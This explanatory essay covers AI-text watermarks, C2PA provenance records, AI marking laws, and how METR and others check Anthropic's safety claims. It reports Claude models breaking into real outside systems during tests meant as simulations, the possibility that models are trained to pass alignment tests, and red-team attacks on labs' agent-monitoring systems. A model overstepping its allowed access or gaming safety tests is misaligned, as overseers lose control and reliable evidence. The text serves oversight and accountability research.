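A detector infers the origin of a text from its style. A watermark is a pattern that an AI company adds to the text, so anyone with the company's key can look for it directly. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains Anthropic's version, which is based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

When a language model writes, several words would often do equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast", and the model normally picks one at random. With a watermark, the pick depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but somebody with the key can later count how often the words in the text match the ones the key would have produced.

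In a simplified watermark with two equally good words at each point, a human writer would match the key about half the time by luck. The chance of matching it at all of 20 points is about one in a million. If the author rewrites some sentences and only 15 of the 20 still match, the evidence is much weaker, since human text would match at least that many about 2 per cent of the time. In a text ten times as long, the chance of human text matching at least 150 of 200 points is less than one in a billion. Watermarks therefore work better on a chapter than on a paragraph. They also work poorly on facts and computer code, where the model has few equally good words to choose from.

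A detected watermark does not prove that AI wrote the text. Anthropic says it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Claude's translation of a novel written without AI would carry the watermark, because Claude chose every word of the translation. If Claude only proofreads a text, it may make too few changes for the watermark to be detected.

Finding no watermark proves even less, because the text may come from an older model, another company's model with a different key, or a downloadable model that adds no watermark. Heavy rewriting can also remove a watermark. To confirm "no AI", a publisher would need a negative result for every model. It may not even have access to Anthropic's text detector, which is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, media, researchers and educational bodies, and to selected businesses, according to the company's *How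 Claude marks AI-generated content*.

Files can also carry a signed record of their origin. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include OpenAI. When a program that follows the standard creates or edits an image, it attaches a note saying what it did and signs the note with a cryptographic key. Changing the note breaks the signature, so a forger cannot easily pass off an image as another company's work. The note is much easier to lose than to forge, because a screenshot, an upload or a change of file format can delete it.

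A writing history records how a document grew. NeurIPS asked for an online version history, which is stronger evidence than a folder of drafts. The company hosting the document normally keeps the dates, so an author accused in June cannot easily fake a history for January. But the history only records when words entered the document, so it cannot show whether the author retyped them from a chatbot's reply.

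| Evidence | What it proves | What its absence proves | Who can remove or fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High detector score | The text resembles AI writing | Only that the text doesn't, which is good evidence against plain AI text | Disguised AI text may escape, and AI-edited human text may be flagged |
| Text watermark | One company's model probably wrote, translated or heavily edited the text | Almost nothing | Heavy rewriting can remove it, and running human text through the model can add it |
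| C2PA record | The signer's tool created or processed the file | Nothing | Anyone can lose it by accident, but forging it requires a trusted signing key |
| Writing history | The document grew over the recorded period | Very little, since many honest authors keep none | The author can delete it or build it up from copied text |

Of these, only the writing history helps an honest author prove she did the work herself, and it is also the one she controls most.

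### Pictures and music

Images are easier to trace than text. Since May 2026, OpenAI has put a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark in the pictures its tools generate. The watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the record. OpenAI also offers a public tool that looks for both (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). If the tool finds nothing, it gives no conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the picture. Readers can therefore check pictures themselves, but they can't check text for Claude's watermark.

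InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta uses C2PA records too, and the industry has largely settled on this standard for images, sound and video. But a record informs viewers only if the platform shows it, and the platforms in Indicator's test labelled AI images inconsistently.

Photographers may soon be able to prove that a camera took their pictures. A camera can sign a picture as it takes it, and California will require many new devices to record information about a picture's origin from 2028. The scene could still be staged. Novelists have no equivalent proof, because a keyboard cannot certify that the typist composed the words.

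Checking is further behind in music. OpenAI began watermarking the sound its tools generate in July 2026 and extended its public tool to audio files, but a song may combine a generated voice with instruments played by people, and a watermark in the voice doesn't show how the rest was made. 404 Media reports that Spotify carries so much unlabelled AI music that people have built their own websites to detect and label it. A wrongly accused musician has one advantage over a novelist, because she can play the song in front of a witness, though this doesn't show that she composed it.

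### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the European Union, China and California have made some kinds of marking compulsory.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start of marking duty** | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| **Covers text** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Hidden mark** | All providers of generative AI | Services that generate content | Providers with more than a million monthly users |
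| **Visible label** | Deepfakes and some texts on public affairs | Content likely to mislead the public | Users must have the option of adding one |

The EU's duties come from Article 50 of its AI Act. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave the extra four months to systems on the market before 2 August. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that this delay did not apply to the other transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission. The law firm Ropes & Gray puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

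Anthropic says it introduced its text watermark to comply with this law and applies it worldwide, since it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. OpenAI announced on 5 October that it was extending its marking to text in the EU. The EU rules have therefore done more to help outsiders check AI text than any promise the companies made.

California's Act requires large providers to put a hidden mark in generated images, video and sound, and to offer users a visible one, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). Providers must also supply a free detection tool, but the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists only those three kinds of content for it. The Act starts on 2 August, although *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Josh Becker's office (2026), puts it a day earlier. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms will have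 to let users inspect the hidden information. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, according to TechInformed, so a single breach lasting a year would cost a provider about $1.8 million.

China's labelling measures go further by also placing duties on platforms and users. Users who publish AI-generated content online must declare it. The platform must check the file for a hidden mark and, if it finds one, label the post as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user has declared AI use, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging the marks.

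In Europe, publishers must label AI-generated text only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under these laws, a novelist in Paris or Los Angeles who pastes a chatbot's chapter into her book therefore doesn't have to tell her readers. She would have to declare it if she posted the chapter on a Chinese website.

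## What would make an AI laboratory's safety claims checkable?

An AI laboratory holds most of the evidence for its own safety claims, whereas a detector can test a novel for AI-written text without the novelist's help. How outsiders could check a safety claim depends on what evidence would confirm it.

| Claim | What would confirm it | Example | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model is safe enough to release" | Outside testing of the model | METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 | Stronger models that the company keeps for itself |
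| "AI has not yet doubled the speed of our research" | Internal records | METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026 | Records that the company declines to share |
| "AI lets our researchers try more ideas" | Interviews with staff | METR's interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees | Whatever staff don't know, misjudge or prefer not to mention |
| "We did no pretraining in December" | Technical proof of what the chips ran | Signed records from every chip, so far only a proposal | Work on chips that the records don't cover |

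Staff can be honest and still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Faster individual work may not speed up model improvement by the same amount, because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and may lead nowhere.

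Outsiders can also test a company's internal defences if the company gives them access. METR's *Updates* page lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In one, a METR employee attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

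### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. METR has repeatedly accepted the conclusion of such an argument but rejected the reasoning.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

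The next report came out in August and covered models up to 15 July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

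If they are right, the claim could become false without anyone changing the safeguards, because a more capable model would remove the main reason for believing it.

In November METR reviewed the same report's section on AI-driven research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was literally true of that number, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But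 it found that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for it.

METR published its own estimate the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains how uncertain this estimate is. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

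### Access, money and the right to redact

METR had very different access for its October review and its November assessment.

| | October review of misalignment risk | November assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Anthropic's internal risk report | Scores of unreleased models, training and staffing data, polls, interviews |
| **Effort** | "Relatively lightweight" | Eleven weeks, equal to about two and a half full-time staff |
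| **Anthropic's rights** | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact anything that was not already public |
| **What Anthropic redacted** | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the stronger rights in October but used none of them. In November METR had seen much more, so Anthropic wanted to keep more secret. Closer access therefore doesn't automatically give the public more evidence.

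*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even in November, METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. After its first review, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer who was trying to game them.

Anthropic did not pay for the November assessment, but it supplied its models free, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. Donors fund METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR could therefore survive a quarrel with Anthropic financially, but donors can't replace the access Anthropic provides.

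In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people moved into the company's offices, with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

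Preparing for a reviewer can uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were meant to be simulations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

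### What is a secret reviewer's word worth?

When a reviewer's evidence is also secret, the reader has a second opinion but still can't check it. The opinion's value depends on how likely the reviewer was to notice a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a laboratory's risk is low, as it claims. If the risk is low, the reviewer will agree 95 per cent of the time.

| Chance that the reviewer agrees even if the risk is high | Reader's confidence if the reviewer agrees | If the reviewer disagrees |
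|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 13% |
| 80% | 73% | 37% |

When a reviewer would miss most problems, their agreement barely raises a reader's confidence, but their disagreement lowers it a lot. METR's October review is closer to this case, since the reviewers themselves doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so their criticism is stronger evidence than their agreement. Their criticism is also more credible because METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for later work and had little to gain by inventing faults.

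In November, METR could tell readers not only its verdict but also that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether a finding depended on it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures don't let anyone repeat the analysis, but they stop the company from presenting an incomplete report as complete. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so experts might have disagreed even if they had seen it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

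Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December but conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the evidence does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

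His request would add another reader who has no shares in the company and does not need its cooperation. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports a call for the US Congress to subpoena the company.

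### What does a false statement cost?

Laws can make a false safety claim riskier even if nobody inspects the laboratory. In the honesty condition, they mainly increase L, the loss on exposure. Whistleblower protection also increases q, the chance of exposure.

| Law | In force | What it requires | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
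| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar duties; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; give the European Commission accurate information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

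SB 53 lets a large developer decide most of what its framework contains. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release would threaten security, but it must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years. Keeping the original lets investigators later compare what the company knew with what it published.

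Whether a fine deters a laboratory from breaking its promise depends heavily on the fine's size. In the earlier example, a laboratory lost $800 million by keeping its promise to pause. A $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision, even if exposure were certain. If the laboratory had an annual turnover of $40 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.2 billion, and the expected fine would outweigh the $800 million loss if the chance of exposure were at least 67 per cent. These are maximum fines, though, and breaking a promise openly is not the same offence as lying about it.

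Developers can show that they comply with the EU's rules by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, but Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. The Commission can also demand documents and appoint its own experts to examine a model. Unlike METR, these experts don't need an invitation, but the public won't necessarily see what they find.

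California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. Other staff rely on the state's general law, which protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

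If whistleblower protection raised each insider's chance of reporting a false claim from 2 to 4 per cent, the chance that at least one of 15 insiders would report it would rise from 26 to 46 per cent. That could do more for honesty than a larger fine that a company never expects to pay.

Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a laboratory for a false safety claim yet. The European Commission has had the power to do so for only four months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied it, and the two sides disagreed about how to read the framework. Such ambiguity makes it hard to enforce a law that holds companies to their own commitments.

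### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement, known as an S-1. Investors who buy the shares can sue over a material false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sells $20 billion of shares and their price falls by 10 per cent when the truth comes out, the claims could reach about $2 billion.

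Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, which the company can meet by either observing the acceleration or expecting it. In an amended S-1 on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

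The filing therefore conceded the threshold but did not admit that the August report had been wrong. Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further, and thought after reading METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about current models. It is also unclear whether METR's review, the fear of lawsuits or something else prompted the statement.

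Still, a company may be less tempted to understate faster research to investors than in a risk report, because investors may welcome it, while people who care about safety worry about it. In a share offering, the company may be tempted to exaggerate instead. If it must tell both groups the same thing, it has less room to lie in either direction.

Securities law has gaps too. It protects investors, so a danger that falls mainly on other people matters only if it could affect the value of the shares. American law usually shields companies from lawsuits over cautiously worded forecasts, though not those made in a first public offering. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a company's silence unless it makes something the company did say misleading. Saying nothing about a test therefore carries less legal risk for a laboratory than describing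 it misleadingly.

### Auditors and proof from the chips

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic in 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. But these are still arrangements between Anthropic and evaluators it chose.

AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed grading audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of four levels, auditors have limited time and access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, an audit should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Today's reviews are much closer to the lowest level.

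Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with agreed rules, but AI companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, for example. A company may also report good scores on alignment tests because it trained the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

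Technical proof would reduce the need to trust either the laboratory or the auditor. A laboratory can start by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a model, a short code calculated from its weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but if the laboratory later substitutes another model, the fingerprint won't match. Publishing a fingerprint is already easy, but a match alone proves only that two files are the same, not that the laboratory tested the model properly or uses it to serve customers.

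The next step is to prove what a computer did with the model. Some processors and AI chips have a protected mode that signs a statement about the program they ran. An auditor could supply a secret test, the laboratory could supply a secret model, and the chip could sign the score without revealing the test to the laboratory or the model to the auditor. This hardware is already on sale, but in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its signing keys with cheap equipment. A laboratory usually has physical access to the machines it uses.

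Cryptography can avoid relying on the chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers used in it. A 2024 system called zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That would be tolerable for a few test questions, but impractical for all of a leading laboratory's work with much larger models.

Training takes far more computing than answering a question, so verifiers would probably check only samples of it. The laboratory would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give the verifier a digital fingerprint of each copy, which would reveal any later changes. The verifier would then repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals and compare the results. If the laboratory had falsified 20 of 1,000 intervals, repeating 100 at random would give the verifier an 88 per cent chance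 of finding at least one false interval, using about a tenth of the computing of the original run. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the verifier has to allow for small discrepancies, which a cheat might exploit.

None of this would have confirmed Anthropic's delay, because a valid record of one training run does not rule out another run on different chips. To prove that no pretraining took place in December, a laboratory would have to account for all its chips, including rented ones, and show what each was doing. Fingerprints are ready to use and protected chips are partly ready, but accounting for a whole laboratory's computing is still a research project.

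### Objections to letting outsiders in

Every outsider who sees a laboratory's secrets could leak them or be hacked. METR (2026) reports two security incidents of its own this year. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses.

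Restricting access to information reduces this risk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. Having evaluators work in the laboratory's offices on its equipment should also help, since fewer files have to leave. These precautions address the objection to giving evaluators access better than the objection to publishing their findings. Publishing a redacted detail could do harm if it would help rivals build dangerous models faster. Outsiders cannot tell such a detail from one that is merely valuable to the company, which is a good reason to give redacted details to a regulator or a parliamentary committee in confidence.

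Auditors may also become too friendly with the companies they assess. METR avoids the most obvious conflict by not taking payment from them, but it still depends on good relations with them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that this influenced the project's design, for example by letting companies withdraw silently. Readers who see results only for the companies that stayed may get too favourable a picture. METR's criticism of Anthropic is evidence against outright capture, but a company can still respond to an unwelcome review by choosing a different auditor next time.

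Under Gujarat's reform, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. A similar reform for AI laboratories would need a law guaranteeing evaluators access, a common fund to pay them, and enough qualified evaluators to assign at random. The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to fix.

Compulsory audits could also turn into box-ticking. If the law specifies a list of tests, companies will learn to pass them, and the list will soon be out of date. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August report, the report's best task-based tests for automated research had already become too easy to measure further progress. METR's reviews show how to avoid part of the problem. Its staff examined whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and so found the weak survey and the misleading "not yet by a factor of 2". Checking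 only that a survey had been completed would have missed both. But such reviews depend on expert judgement, so two good auditors may disagree.

Finally, liability can make companies say less. Anthropic now has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin calls the framework weaker than that policy and objects that it contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. If companies put their firm promises in documents that the law doesn't cover, fines for violating the documents it does cover will achieve little.

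Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum that companies must disclose, so that silence is also a violation, and by protecting honest mistakes. SB 53 already exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Liability has not stopped companies from admitting failures. In August 2026, with SB 53 in force, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. The people best placed to discover such a gap work for the company, so punishing every admission would mostly discourage them from recording what they find.
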